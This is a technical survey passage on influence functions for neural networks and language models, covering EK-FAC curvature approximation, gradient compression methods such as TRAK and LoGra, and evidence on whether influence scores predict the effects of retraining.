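Take one layer that multiplies an input vector a, of M numbers, by a weight matrix W to give an output vector u, of P numbers. Let b be the gradient of the loss with respect to u. By the chain rule, the gradient for the weight in row i and column j is bᵢaⱼ, so the whole gradient is the matrix baᵀ. K-FAC calculates b with labels drawn at random from the model's own predictions in place of the true ones. For language models and ordinary classifiers, averaging the products of such gradients gives exactly the Gauss-Newton matrix. The entry for the weights Wᵢⱼ and Wₖₗ is therefore the average of

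bᵢaⱼ · bₖaₗ.

K-FAC makes two approximations. It sets every entry that links weights in different layers to zero, so each layer has a separate block. Within a block, it treats a and b as statistically independent, which replaces the average of the product with a product of averages:

average(bᵢbₖ) × average(aⱼaₗ).

The block then depends on only two small matrices, A = average(aaᵀ) and B = average(bbᵀ). It is their Kronecker product, the table of every entry of A multiplied by every entry of B. The inverse of a Kronecker product is the Kronecker product of the inverses, so for a gradient V, arranged in the shape of the weight matrix, the inverse product is simply

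B⁻¹ V A⁻¹.

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block of the curvature matrix has 10¹² entries and would take up four terabytes. The factors A and B have 10⁶ entries each and together take up eight megabytes. Inverting the full block would take about 10¹⁸ operations, while inverting both factors takes about 2 × 10⁹.

### The eigenvalue correction

The independence assumption is often wrong. For example, in a layer with one input and one output, a² and b² might each be 4 on half the examples and 0 on the rest. A and B are then both 2, so K-FAC gives a curvature of 4. The true average of a²b² is 8 if a and b are nonzero on the same examples, and 0 if they are nonzero on different ones.

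George and colleagues proposed a correction in 2018, which gives EK-FAC. Any symmetric matrix has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, along which it only stretches, and the amounts of stretching are its eigenvalues. The eigenvectors of the K-FAC block come from pairing each eigenvector of A with each eigenvector of B, and K-FAC takes the product of the two eigenvalues as the curvature in the paired direction. For the 1,000-by-1,000 layer, it produces a million curvatures from only 2,000 numbers. EK-FAC keeps the directions but measures each curvature separately. If the columns of Q_A and Q_B are the eigenvectors, it computes

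Λᵢⱼ = average of ((Q_Bᵀ baᵀ Q_A)ᵢⱼ)²,

which takes another pass over some training data. In the one-weight example, this gives exactly 8 or 0.

To compute the damped inverse product, the program rotates the gradient into the eigenvector directions, divides each entry by Λᵢⱼ + λ, and rotates the result back. For the 1,000-by-1,000 layer, it must store two tables of eigenvectors and one of curvatures. These hold 3 × 10⁶ numbers, three times as many as the layer has weights. The ratio rises to 5.25 for a layer with four times as many outputs as inputs.

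EK-FAC corrects the amount of stretching along each direction but not the directions themselves, so they remain wrong if the true curvature has principal directions that no pairing of eigenvectors matches. It also still ignores all links between layers.

### Reaching 52 billion parameters

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied EK-FAC to four language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. Earlier work had applied influence functions to models with at most 300 million parameters. Fitting EK-FAC took a lot of computation, but they did it only once per model. Each query's inverse-Hessian-vector product then took only a few matrix multiplications per layer.

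A language model uses the same weights to process every token (a word or piece of a word) in a training sequence, so the gradient is a sum of terms baᵀ, one per token. The single-layer derivation leaves this out. Grosse and colleagues fitted A and B as if the tokens were independent, but measured the curvatures Λ on the full sums. This makes the curvature right on average in each of the chosen directions, although the approximation can miss interactions between them.

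Once the inverse product took little compute, calculating the training gradients became the bottleneck. Searching the entire pretraining corpus would have taken as much compute as pretraining, and searching separately for each query would have multiplied that by the number of queries. Grosse and colleagues tried two ways to avoid this.

The first was to filter the text before computing any gradients. They ranked sequences with TF-IDF, a standard search technique that scores documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight, and kept the top 10,000 for each query. This filter takes little compute but biases the results, because it discards sequences that are related to the query in meaning but not in wording. Those sequences are some of the most interesting for studying how a model generalises.

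The second was query batching. A training example's gradient does not depend on the query, so a program can calculate it once, compare it with many queries and discard it. All the query vectors must fit in memory at once, and each is normally as large as the model, so Grosse and colleagues compressed them. Before multiplication by the inverse, a query's gradient matrix has a rank no higher than its number of tokens, so a small number of columns and rows is enough to rebuild it. The multiplication destroys this property, but they found that a rank-32 approximation still barely changed the scores. For a 1,000-by-1,000 layer, this approximation takes 64,000 numbers instead of a million. The compression let them hold hundreds of queries in memory.

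For most of their experiments, they scanned at least 10 million unfiltered sequences of 512 tokens each, or about 5 billion tokens. This was a small part of the corpus, so they probably missed sequences more influential than any they found. Extrapolating from the distribution of scores, they estimated that for most queries, about 5 million random sequences would contain as many highly influential ones as the TF-IDF filter's top ten.

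Grosse and colleagues checked the scores' accuracy by comparing them with the PBRF, which they found by optimising its objective directly. They used small networks trained on tabular data and on images, with 500 random training examples for each test. EK-FAC's correlation with the PBRF was about as high as LiSSA's on every task, and both did better than a plain dot product of gradients. The results were similar for five queries on the 810-million-parameter language model. For ten queries, EK-FAC was orders of magnitude faster than LiSSA, even including the time to fit EK-FAC.

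The checks support EK-FAC as a substitute for LiSSA, but none compared the scores with the results of actual retraining or covered the three larger models. Even on the 810-million-parameter model, Grosse and colleagues could only approximate the PBRF, by running many optimisation steps.

They also computed influence only through the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately, and treated the attention layers, which move information between tokens, as fixed. The MLP layers hold most of the parameters, but the scores omit any influence that passes through attention weights. Bao and colleagues later found that MLP parameters contributed proportionally more to their estimates than attention parameters did, which makes the omission less worrying.

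Grosse and colleagues studied only pretrained models. Bao and colleagues extended the method to fine-tuned models, which are trained further on a second dataset. They assume that fine-tuning keeps the parameters close to their pretrained values, and represent this with a penalty on the distance between the two. A pretraining example then affects the query by shifting the pretrained parameters, which in turn shifts the fine-tuned ones. The score therefore contains two inverse curvature matrices, one for each stage, and EK-FAC approximates both.

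### Does better curvature give better scores?

Influence functions rest on assumptions that neural networks violate, so a more exact Hessian won't necessarily produce more useful scores. To measure usefulness, many researchers now use the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) proposed in *TRAK*. To compute it, they train models on random subsets of the training data, often half of it, and record each model's output on a query. They then predict each output by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in that model's subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs. An LDS of 1 means the scores put the subsets in exactly the right order, and 0 means they carry no information about the order.

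In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) measured the LDS with five versions of the curvature. They trained networks small enough for the full Hessian to be computed on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, and retrained about 5,000 times per setting. More exact curvature generally gave better scores. The full Hessian and G did best, followed by G without links between layers, then EK-FAC, then K-FAC. The gaps were smaller later in training and larger in deeper networks.

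The approximations that added the most error to the curvature matrix were not always the ones that lowered LDS the most. In an eight-layer network trained for 1,000 passes over the data, ignoring the links between layers caused only 8% of the error in the curvature but 47% of the drop in LDS. After only ten passes, replacing the Hessian with G caused 4% of the error and 72% of the drop. EK-FAC therefore corrects a large numerical error, but much of the drop in LDS comes from approximations that it shares with K-FAC.

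It is unclear how far this applies to language models. Hong and colleagues did not test transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Instead of damping, they discarded all directions with a curvature below a fixed threshold. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) found no clear benefit from the eigenvalue correction in models of the GPT-2 type trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens.

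Hong and colleagues describe a method called ASTRA that combines the two families of solver. It uses EK-FAC to even out the curvature across directions, then runs a LiSSA-like iteration. The iteration needs fewer steps as a result, and it can correct errors that EK-FAC alone would leave.

The opposite approach is to replace H with the identity matrix, which leaves a dot product of two gradients. TracIn, for example, adds up these products over several points in training. This avoids computing the inverse but also discards the information about how other examples constrain the model. In the two-pixel example, using the identity gives the wrong sign, so a harmful 7 looks helpful. Grosse and colleagues found that the sequences with the highest dot products had no noticeable relationship to the query, whereas EK-FAC's top sequences clearly shared words with it.

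Sindlinger and colleagues tested the shortcut on pretraining data. They trained models with and without the sentences that showed a particular grammatical pattern or stated a particular fact, then checked whether the highest-scoring training examples came from those sentences. K-FAC was the most reliable for all four grammatical patterns, and the identity matrix did worst overall.

A bad approximation of the inverse can be worse than none. *Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) tested several methods on finding 66 toxic examples among 10,000 conversations. On a measure where 1 means a perfect ranking, comparing gradients without curvature scored 0.631, while DataInf, which uses a fast approximation of the inverse, scored 0.152.

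### Compressing the gradients

Query batching reduces the computation spent on training gradients, but each new batch of queries requires calculating them all again. Full-size gradients would take too much space to store. One gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 32 gigabytes, so 10 million would take up 320 petabytes. Shrinking each gradient to 4,096 numbers would reduce the total to about 160 gigabytes.

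Projection methods do this by multiplying each gradient by a matrix P with k rows, where k is far smaller than the number of parameters. The influence becomes

−(P∇L(q))ᵀ (PHPᵀ)⁻¹ (P∇L(z)),

and the matrix to invert is only k by k. After one pass over the training data, answering a query is a search for similar vectors in a database, and fast software for that already exists.

TRAK, which Park and colleagues introduced along with the LDS, fills P with random numbers. A theorem by Johnson and Lindenstrauss guarantees that random projection approximately preserves dot products. TRAK treats the network as a logistic regression whose inputs are the projected gradients, and uses the Newton-step formula without its leverage correction, which Park and colleagues dropped because it made little difference. They average over several models trained on random subsets to reduce the effects of chance in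 training, and set small scores to zero.

Datamodels learn scores directly from the results of retraining on many subsets, which can take tens of thousands of training runs. On image classifiers and BERT, TRAK reached a similar linear datamodeling score (LDS) with less than a hundredth of the computation on average. But it needs more than one trained model for its best results, which is a serious expense when a single model costs millions.

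The theorem about dot products does not quite apply to influence functions, because their score has an inverse Hessian between the two vectors. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* examines this step mathematically.

A 2026 paper shows that projecting from d dimensions down to k shrinks an example's influence on itself by a factor of about k/d, but shrinks the upper limit on scores between unrelated examples only by √(k/d). If k is a hundredth of d, self-influence falls about a hundredfold, while the limit on scores between unrelated examples falls only tenfold. If k is too small, influential examples can become indistinguishable from the rest.

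A large k requires a lot of memory to store P. Choe and colleagues calculate that projecting the gradients of an 8-billion-parameter model to about 4,000 numbers with an ordinary P would require a matrix of 128 terabytes. Their method, LoGra, uses the same structure as K-FAC. A layer's gradient is a sum of terms baᵀ, so LoGra shrinks a and b separately and then multiplies them. For a 1,000-by-1,000 layer, two 32-by-1,000 matrices reduce the million-number gradient to 32 × 32 = 1,024 numbers. The two matrices have 64,000 entries in total, compared with about a billion for a single matrix that does the same job. For the 8-billion-parameter model, LoGra reduces the projection matrices from 128 terabytes to about one gigabyte, and the program never has to form a full gradient.

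Choe and colleagues also argue that discarding most directions is less drastic than it sounds, because damping already does something similar. If we scale gradients so that a typical example's gradient has the same size in every direction, a direction with curvature μ has weight μ/(μ + λ) in the damped influence. With λ = 1, the weight is 0.91 for a curvature of 10 and 0.01 for a curvature of 0.01. Projection replaces this gradual reduction with a sharp cut-off. One version of LoGra therefore uses K-FAC to choose the directions with the most curvature, rather than random ones.

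LoGra processed up to 6,500 times as much data per second as EK-FAC and used a fifth of the GPU memory when both were run on Llama3-8B-Instruct with a billion-token dataset. Choe and colleagues measured LoGra's accuracy against retraining only on much smaller models, where it was competitive with methods that need more computation. For the Llama model, they judged the results by whether the top training texts resembled the model's output, which is weak evidence because resemblance is a poor guide to influence.

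TrackStar, by Chang and colleagues, also projects each layer's gradient from both sides. It estimates the curvature from the compressed gradients of both the training examples and the queries, and rescales every gradient to length 1. Rescaling stops a few examples with huge gradients from ranking at the top for every query, but the scores no longer estimate how much the loss would change. Rescaling can also favour very short texts. Sindlinger and colleagues, who rescaled gradients in the same way, found that 22% of the top results for factual queries were fragments without a finite verb, such as a place name followed by a date. TrackStar was still slightly better than K-FAC at finding sentences that stated a given fact.

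### Training a small model to predict the scores

Computing even compressed gradients requires running the large model forwards and backwards on every training example. Kachler and colleagues avoid this by training a small text encoder, Influcoder, to approximate influence scores. They calculate real scores for a sample of training examples and queries, then train the encoder to give an example and a query similar vectors when the example has high influence on the query. Scoring a new text takes one pass through the encoder.

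With Qwen3-4B as the large model, a 68-million-parameter encoder was 35 times faster than LoGra and 18 times faster than LoGra run on a smaller stand-in from the same model family. In the search for toxic examples, Influcoder scored 0.646 and took about six minutes, including training. LESS, which compares the gradients of a small set of added weights, scored 0.659 and took 80 minutes.

Influcoder's accuracy is limited by that of the scores it imitates, which leave out the inverse Hessian. Its accuracy also drops sharply on kinds of text absent from its training data. This is a particular problem when investigating unexpected behaviour, because nobody knows in advance what kind of text caused it.

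### Software and a comparison of methods

In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) describe an open-source library that includes EK-FAC, TRAK, TrackStar and the identity shortcut. They used it to compare four attribution methods on the same task. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, retrained it 400 times on subsets of the data and calculated the LDS for 50 queries. EK-FAC scored 0.257 and TrackStar 0.184. The other two methods also use information from earlier in training and scored higher, with SOURCE at 0.387 and MAGIC, which differentiates through the entire training run, at 0.983. Because MAGIC scored close to 1 on the same task, much of EK-FAC's shortfall must have a cause other than chance variation in retraining.

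In the table, the two LDS figures for GPT-2 come from one test, and the results for LiSSA and the identity come from another. Different tests used different models and measures, so the table cannot be used to rank all the methods.

| Method | Main cost | Storage | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjugate gradients | Repeated passes over the training data for each query | A few vectors the size of the model | Close to retraining for logistic regression (Koh and Liang) |
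| LiSSA | Often thousands of Hessian-vector products per query | A few vectors the size of the model | Similar to EK-FAC against the PBRF (Grosse and colleagues) |
| EK-FAC | One fit per model, then all training gradients for each batch of queries | At least three times the weights covered | LDS 0.257 on GPT-2 (Quirke and colleagues) |
| Identity | All training gradients, but no curvature | No curvature matrix | Below EK-FAC and LiSSA against the PBRF (Grosse and colleagues) |
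| TRAK | Several trained models and one pass over the data with each | k numbers per example and model | LDS similar to datamodels (Park and colleagues) |
| LoGra | One pass over the data, then a vector search | A small projected gradient per example and layer | Competitive with costlier methods on small models (Choe and colleagues) |
| TrackStar | Passes to fit the curvature and store gradients, then a vector search | 1,024 numbers per example and layer in the GPT-2 test | LDS 0.184 on GPT-2 (Quirke and colleagues) |
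| Influcoder | Training an encoder, then one encoder pass per example | 512 numbers per example | 0.646 against 0.659 for LESS at finding toxic texts (Kachler and colleagues) |

The Bergson library can keep compressed gradients on disk for later queries, or score training examples as they stream past and store only the results. Streaming avoids lossy compression, but the queries have to be fixed in advance. Two older libraries are Kronfluence, which specialises in K-FAC and EK-FAC, and dattri, which covers a wider range of methods and includes a set of benchmarks, but mostly for small models.

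Memory still limits which method a researcher can use. On one machine with eight A100 GPUs, Quirke and colleagues could run the identity shortcut on a model with 72 billion parameters, but they could run EK-FAC only on models with up to 14 billion, in both Bergson and Kronfluence.

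## What an influence score measures in a neural network

LiSSA, EK-FAC and the other methods for large models approximate the influence formula. Even an exact calculation might not predict the effect of retraining without an example, because deep networks violate the assumptions used to derive the formula. Some researchers concluded that influence scores for deep networks are unreliable. Others argue that the scores accurately measure a different quantity from the one they were tested against.

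### How a deep network breaks the premises

The derivation assumes that the average loss has a single lowest point, which retraining always reaches. This assumption fails even for a tiny network with two layers of one weight each, a and b, which predicts abx from an input x. If the data lie on the line y = x, every pair with ab = 1 fits them perfectly, including (1, 1) and (2, ½). The pair that training reaches depends on where it starts. Gradient descent with small steps goes from (½, ½) to (1, 1), but from (2, 0) to about (2.06, 0.49).

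Influence functions can apply to non-convex losses, and Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) call the opposite belief a common misconception in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*. The theorem behind the derivation also holds at a strict local minimum, a point where the loss is lower than at all points immediately around it. The influence function then predicts how that minimum shifts, but not whether a new training run would end at a different one.

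In the two-weight network, the minima form a continuous valley, so none is strict. At (1, 1), all four entries of the Hessian are 1, so the loss has no curvature in the direction where a rises as b falls, and the Hessian has no inverse. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes neural networks in general as singular models whose Hessians cannot be inverted. Damping lets a solver continue but changes the quantity being computed, and the solver adds its own error.

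Training also usually stops before it reaches a minimum, so some of the change after retraining without an example comes from the extra training.

Many networks are not smooth either, because they use ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive one through unchanged, so it has a corner at zero. Deleting a training example can move a unit's input across zero, and the second derivatives at the trained parameters don't capture this change, as with the hinge loss.

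The premise that the change in weight is tiny is the most realistic one. Deleting one example from a set of 60,000 removes only 0.0017% of the total weight. But in a network with more parameters than examples, a single unusual example can have high leverage, however large the dataset is.

### The evidence for fragility

Koh and Liang found a correlation of 0.86 between influence estimates and the results of retraining for one small convolutional network. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested whether this result holds for other networks. They started with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers from three species with four measurements per flower, because a network for it is small enough for them to compute the Hessian exactly. They trained each network for 60,000 steps, then deleted one example at a time and retrained from the trained parameters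 for 7,500 steps.

For a network with one hidden layer, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the results of retraining when the network was trained with weight decay, a form of regularisation, and 0.51 without it. Widening the hidden layer from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and it also fell considerably in networks with eight layers. The largest curvature of the loss grew with depth, which Basu and colleagues suggested as a partial explanation. The solver doesn't seem to be the main cause, because LiSSA did only slightly worse than the exact inverse. The corners of ReLU don't seem to be either, because networks with tanh, a smooth alternative, had similar problems.

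They then tested larger networks on two standard image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). For each test image, they removed the 40 most influential training images one at a time, retraining the network without each. The table gives the rank correlations. The first four columns of results are for the test image with the highest loss, and the last is for an MNIST image with a median loss.

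| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, none | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, none | MNIST, median loss, weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – | 0.82 |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

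The small network has about 2,600 parameters and LeNet has 44,000, while the other three are much deeper. On MNIST, the correlations fell as the networks got larger, and weight decay always raised them. On CIFAR-10, VGG13 and ResNet-18 had higher correlations without it. The correlation also varied widely between test images, from 0.38 to 0.92 even for the small network with weight decay. It was much lower for training images with middling scores than for the most influential ones, so Koh and Liang, who tested only the most influential images, had shown the method at its best.

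On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, the correlations for a ResNet-50 were below 0.15. But Basu and colleagues doubted their own ground truth for this test, because training the original model for two more passes without deleting anything lowered the loss on one of the two test images by 0.679. A change this large could easily hide the effect of deleting one training image.

In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues repeated the Iris experiments 50 times, with different random starting weights each time. Neither depth nor width had a statistically significant effect on the correlation. The largest curvature still grew with network size, which casts doubt on curvature as the explanation. Regularised networks did better, as before. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, however, the larger networks again did badly.

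The repetition is an improvement, since random variation between runs could have produced a trend in the original experiment. But in the Iris experiment, Epifano and colleagues retrained only the last layer and calculated influence only for its weights. With the earlier layers fixed, fitting the last layer of an ordinary classifier is a form of logistic regression, which has a convex loss. We would expect depth to matter less there, so the result does not rule out an effect of depth when the whole network is retrained.

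Epifano and colleagues also criticised the way researchers check the scores. They showed two cases with a rank correlation of about 0.85, but the estimated changes were close to the real ones in only one of them. They also plotted the loss on a test image while retraining from the trained parameters. The loss settled smoothly on Iris but jumped sharply on MNIST, which suggests that the network had left its original minimum. They concluded that the evidence for fragility may come from flawed tests.

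### Splitting the gap into five parts

Bae and colleagues investigated why influence estimates differ from the results of retraining. They started with ordinary leave-one-out retraining and changed the procedure one step at a time until it became the influence estimate. The change in the result at each step accounts for one part of the gap.

The warm-start gap is the difference between retraining from the original random weights (a cold start) and continuing from the trained ones (a warm start). Suppose a model multiplies each of two pixels, A and B, by its own weight and adds the results. Both weights start at 0. One training example lights both pixels, another lights only A, and the correct answer for both is 1. Training ends with the weights at (1, 0). Without the example that lights only A, retraining from (0, 0) gives (½, ½), because both pixels have the same value in the remaining example.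 Continuing from (1, 0) changes nothing, because those weights already fit the remaining example. For a new image that lights only A, the prediction drops from 1 to ½ after a cold start but stays at 1 after a warm start.

The proximity gap comes from damping. Adding λ to the curvature in every direction is equivalent to penalizing movement away from the trained parameters θ̂ by (λ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖². The estimate therefore describes retraining that stays close to θ̂.

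The non-convergence gap appears if training stopped early. In the earlier three-point example, the best slope was 1.643. Suppose training stopped at 1.5. If we delete the point (1, 1) and continue training, the slope rises by 0.192, to 1.692. It would have risen by 0.143 even with all three points, so only 0.049 of the rise is due to the deletion.

The last two parts are errors in the ordinary sense. Linearisation error comes from treating nonlinear functions as linear, and solver error arises because LiSSA only approximates the inverse.

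To measure the five parts, Bae and colleagues deleted 20 random examples from each model's training data, one at a time. They then calculated the average distance between the outputs of the two models on either side of each step. The numbers below can be compared within a row but not between rows, because the models have different kinds of output.

| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
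|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, cancer data | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Multilayer perceptron, Fashion-MNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| AlexNet, MNIST | 13.403 | 0.001 | 0.118 | 0.000 | 0.013 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Two-layer transformer, Penn Treebank text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

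The first three parts together outweigh the other two in every network, although the proximity gap is close to zero in some. The total gap can't exceed the sum of the five distances, and it can be smaller because movements in different directions partly cancel.

In further tests on a multilayer perceptron, longer training reduced the non-convergence gap, and more weight decay reduced all five parts. More damping reduced the linearisation and solver errors but increased the proximity gap. Wider networks had less linearisation error, and depth had no strong effect on any part, contrary to what Basu and colleagues had found.

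### The proximal Bregman response function

Bae and colleagues then removed the first three gaps by changing the target. In place of leave-one-out retraining, they compared influence estimates with the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It gives the parameters θ that minimise

(1/n) Σ D(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θ̂, xᵢ)) + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖²,

where f(θ, x) is the model's output for an input x, and ε = −1/n if we delete z.

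In the first term, a Bregman divergence D replaces the usual training loss. D measures how far the new output is from the trained model's output. It equals the loss at the new output, minus the loss at the old output, minus the change that the loss gradient at the old output would predict. With the squared-error loss ½(u − y)², where u is the new output and û the old one, D is ½(u − û)², which doesn't depend on the correct answer y. The term penalises any departure from the trained model's predictions, whether or not those predictions are correct. For classifiers, it has the same effect as replacing every training label with the probabilities that the trained model predicted.

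The second term removes the effect of z on the parameters. Since ε is negative, a higher loss on z lowers the objective. The third term is the damping penalty, which keeps the parameters close to their trained values.

If ε is zero, the trained parameters minimise the whole expression, even if training stopped early, so any change in the minimiser must come from the deletion. In the line fit that stopped at a slope of 1.5, the PBRF without damping gives a slope of 1.538 after we delete (1, 1). This change of 0.038 is close to the 0.049 that the deletion actually causes, whereas continuing to train gives a change of 0.192.

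Bae and colleagues compared the predicted changes in test loss with the results of each procedure on MNIST. The table gives ordinary (Pearson) correlations.

| Network | Cold-start retraining | Warm-start retraining | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

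Each correlation rests on only 20 deletions. If there were no relationship, a sample of 20 would give a correlation beyond ±0.44 about once in 20 tries, so most of the retraining figures are indistinguishable from zero. The rank correlation for the comparison that gave −0.55 was 0.01, and another table in the paper gives −0.10 for a multilayer perceptron on MNIST, so the −0.55 is not evidence that the scores are inversely related to the effects of retraining. The PBRF figures are clearly above zero, but the 0.81 for ResNet-20 is compatible with a true value from about 0.57 to 0.92.

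The deletions were also random, whereas Basu and colleagues had deleted the examples with the highest scores. Most random deletions barely change the model, so they are a harder test of agreement with retraining.

### Is agreement with the PBRF enough?

Whether the PBRF or retraining is the more useful comparison depends on why someone wants the scores. A developer may want to know why a particular trained model makes a mistake. Retraining from scratch produces a different model, which may differ for reasons unrelated to the deleted example. The PBRF is defined around the developer's existing model and excludes the effect of extra training, which is a nuisance here. It also gives researchers a definite target for testing solvers, and Grosse and colleagues used it to test EK-FAC.

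Another experiment by Bae and colleagues provides evidence that the scores reflect real effects of deletion. They continued training twice from the same parameters, once with all the data and once without the example, and took the difference between the results. This cancels the effect of the extra training without using the PBRF. Across four datasets, the difference correlated with the influence estimates at 0.52 to 0.92, compared with 0.05 to 0.44 for a single warm start.

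Linearising the PBRF gives exactly the damped influence formula with the Gauss-Newton matrix, so the high correlations between influence estimates and the PBRF show that the linearisation and solver errors are small. They don't show that the PBRF is the right target, because both use the same damping and starting point. Changing the damping strength λ also changes the target.

Asking what a model would be like if it had never seen a certain book is asking about a cold start, where the estimates did worst. In the two-pixel model, deleting the example that lights only A halves the cold-start prediction for a new image, but the example has zero influence and deleting it leaves the PBRF unchanged. The zero derivative is correct because, with enough training, giving the example any weight above zero still brings the model's weights to (1, 0). The prediction changes only when the example's weight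 is exactly zero, which a derivative taken at full weight can't detect.

Bae and colleagues answer the charge that influence calculations for networks are simply wrong. Their reply does not support using the scores to predict the result of retraining from scratch. That would require the warm-start gap, the difference between retraining from scratch and retraining from the already trained weights, to be small or to average out.

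### Retraining gives a different answer each time

The fragility tests use leave-one-out retraining as the ground truth, but its results vary randomly from run to run. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) therefore defines an example's effect as an average over this randomness. Measuring that average requires training many models with the example and many without it.

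Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, measured how much noise the random seed adds. They retrained models on random subsets containing half the training data, using 20 or 40 seeds for each subset. They calculated the noise-to-signal ratio, ν, as the variance between seeds divided by the variance between subsets. The median ratio across queries was 3.43 for an image network on CIFAR-10, 0.19 for BERT on a question-answering task and 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text.

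Noise in the retraining results lowers the correlation with any set of scores, however good. If we average R runs per subset,

measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + ν/R).

With one run per subset on CIFAR-10, a perfect method would have a correlation of only 0.48. With five runs it would reach 0.77.

Deleting a single example makes the problem far worse. If the effects of individual examples add up, the variance of the total effect across random halves of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images is 12,500 times the variance across single deletions. If the noise stays the same, ν rises from 3.43 to about 43,000. A perfect method, tested against one new training run per deletion, would then have a correlation of about 0.005.

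Researchers can reduce the noise by using the same random choices in the runs they compare, and increase the signal by testing only the highest-scoring examples, but the measurement still takes a lot of computation. *LoRIF* (2026) reports a leave-one-out test of GPT-2 small on just 1,024 training sequences. For each of 50 seeds, it trained one model on all the sequences and 50 models with one sequence missing, using the same starting weights and batches for all 51. The test took 2,550 training runs to measure the effects of 50 deletions.

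### Predicting a distribution of models

Mlodozeniec and colleagues make this randomness part of the definition of influence by treating training as drawing one model from a probability distribution that depends on the dataset. Deleting an example changes the distribution, and an attribution method should predict how. They describe leave-one-out as "not broken, just noisy", since by this standard a method can be right even if its predictions barely correlate with individual retraining runs.

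Mlodozeniec and colleagues define an example's distributional influence by comparing the distribution of outputs for a query across training runs with and without that example. The comparison can use the average output, the variance or the whole distribution. In a small one-dimensional regression, removing one training point moved the average most, but removing a different point changed the distribution most. The second removal barely moved the average but made the models disagree much more with one another. On MNIST, they used influence functions to pick images whose removal would lower the variance between runs, and retraining confirmed the prediction. Leave-one-out scores from a single run cannot detect such changes in variance.

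They also derive influence functions without assuming a convex loss. Let r be the rate at which the parameters change as z gains weight. If every step of gradient descent has size η and uses all the data, differentiating the step gives

rₜ₊₁ = rₜ − η(Hₜ rₜ + ∇L(z, θₜ)).

This is nearly the same recursion as LiSSA's. r stops changing when Hr = −∇L(z), and solving for r gives the influence formula. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that, with random batches, r approaches the influence function plus a possible component in directions where the loss is flat, provided training runs long enough with suitably shrinking steps and reaches a local minimum. In a small network that predicts concrete strength, the correlation between the two calculations rose to about 0.9 late in training, and the flat directions had almost no effect on the predictions.

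The same formula also follows from a second theorem, which assumes an idealised distribution in which models with lower loss are more likely. Reweighting the training data slightly changes this distribution. As the randomness in the distribution shrinks to zero, shifting each trained model by the influence function approximates the new distribution at least as well as any other smooth shift.

These results explain why influence functions can work for non-convex losses, but they hold only under certain conditions. The first theorem requires that the gradient of z have no component in the flat directions, and it describes the limit of long training, whereas training for many networks stops well before that. Both theorems cover only small changes in weight, so they do not apply to cases like the two-pixel model.

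The distributional account also limits what a user can conclude from a score. If detecting an example's effect takes thousands of training runs, a different random seed would have changed the prediction far more than removing the example. The example may have a real average effect, but calling it the reason for one model's output would be an overstatement.

### When the scores predict retraining

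Recent tests mostly avoid the noise of single deletions by removing large random subsets and averaging over seeds. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) does this, and it can be used to estimate how much of the disagreement between influence scores and retraining is noise. Vary and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and found that EK-FAC scores, averaged over ten trained models, had an LDS of 0.464 against five retraining runs per subset. With ν at 0.39, noise in the retraining lowers the LDS by about 4%, so the noise-free value would be roughly 0.48. The scores therefore partly predict the effect of retraining, but they account for only about a quarter of the variation between subsets, and more seeds would not change that.

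Averaging the scores from several trained models also helps. The scores depend on which trained model we calculate them from, so those from a single model are noisy estimates of the average effect. Vary and colleagues could predict the LDS of a large group of models from the scores of a few, usually two. A researcher can therefore estimate in advance how much another trained model would improve the scores.

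A low LDS can also come from a few badly scaled scores. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* notes that a single extreme value can spoil the prediction for a whole subset. A method might therefore identify the most influential examples correctly and still get a low LDS.

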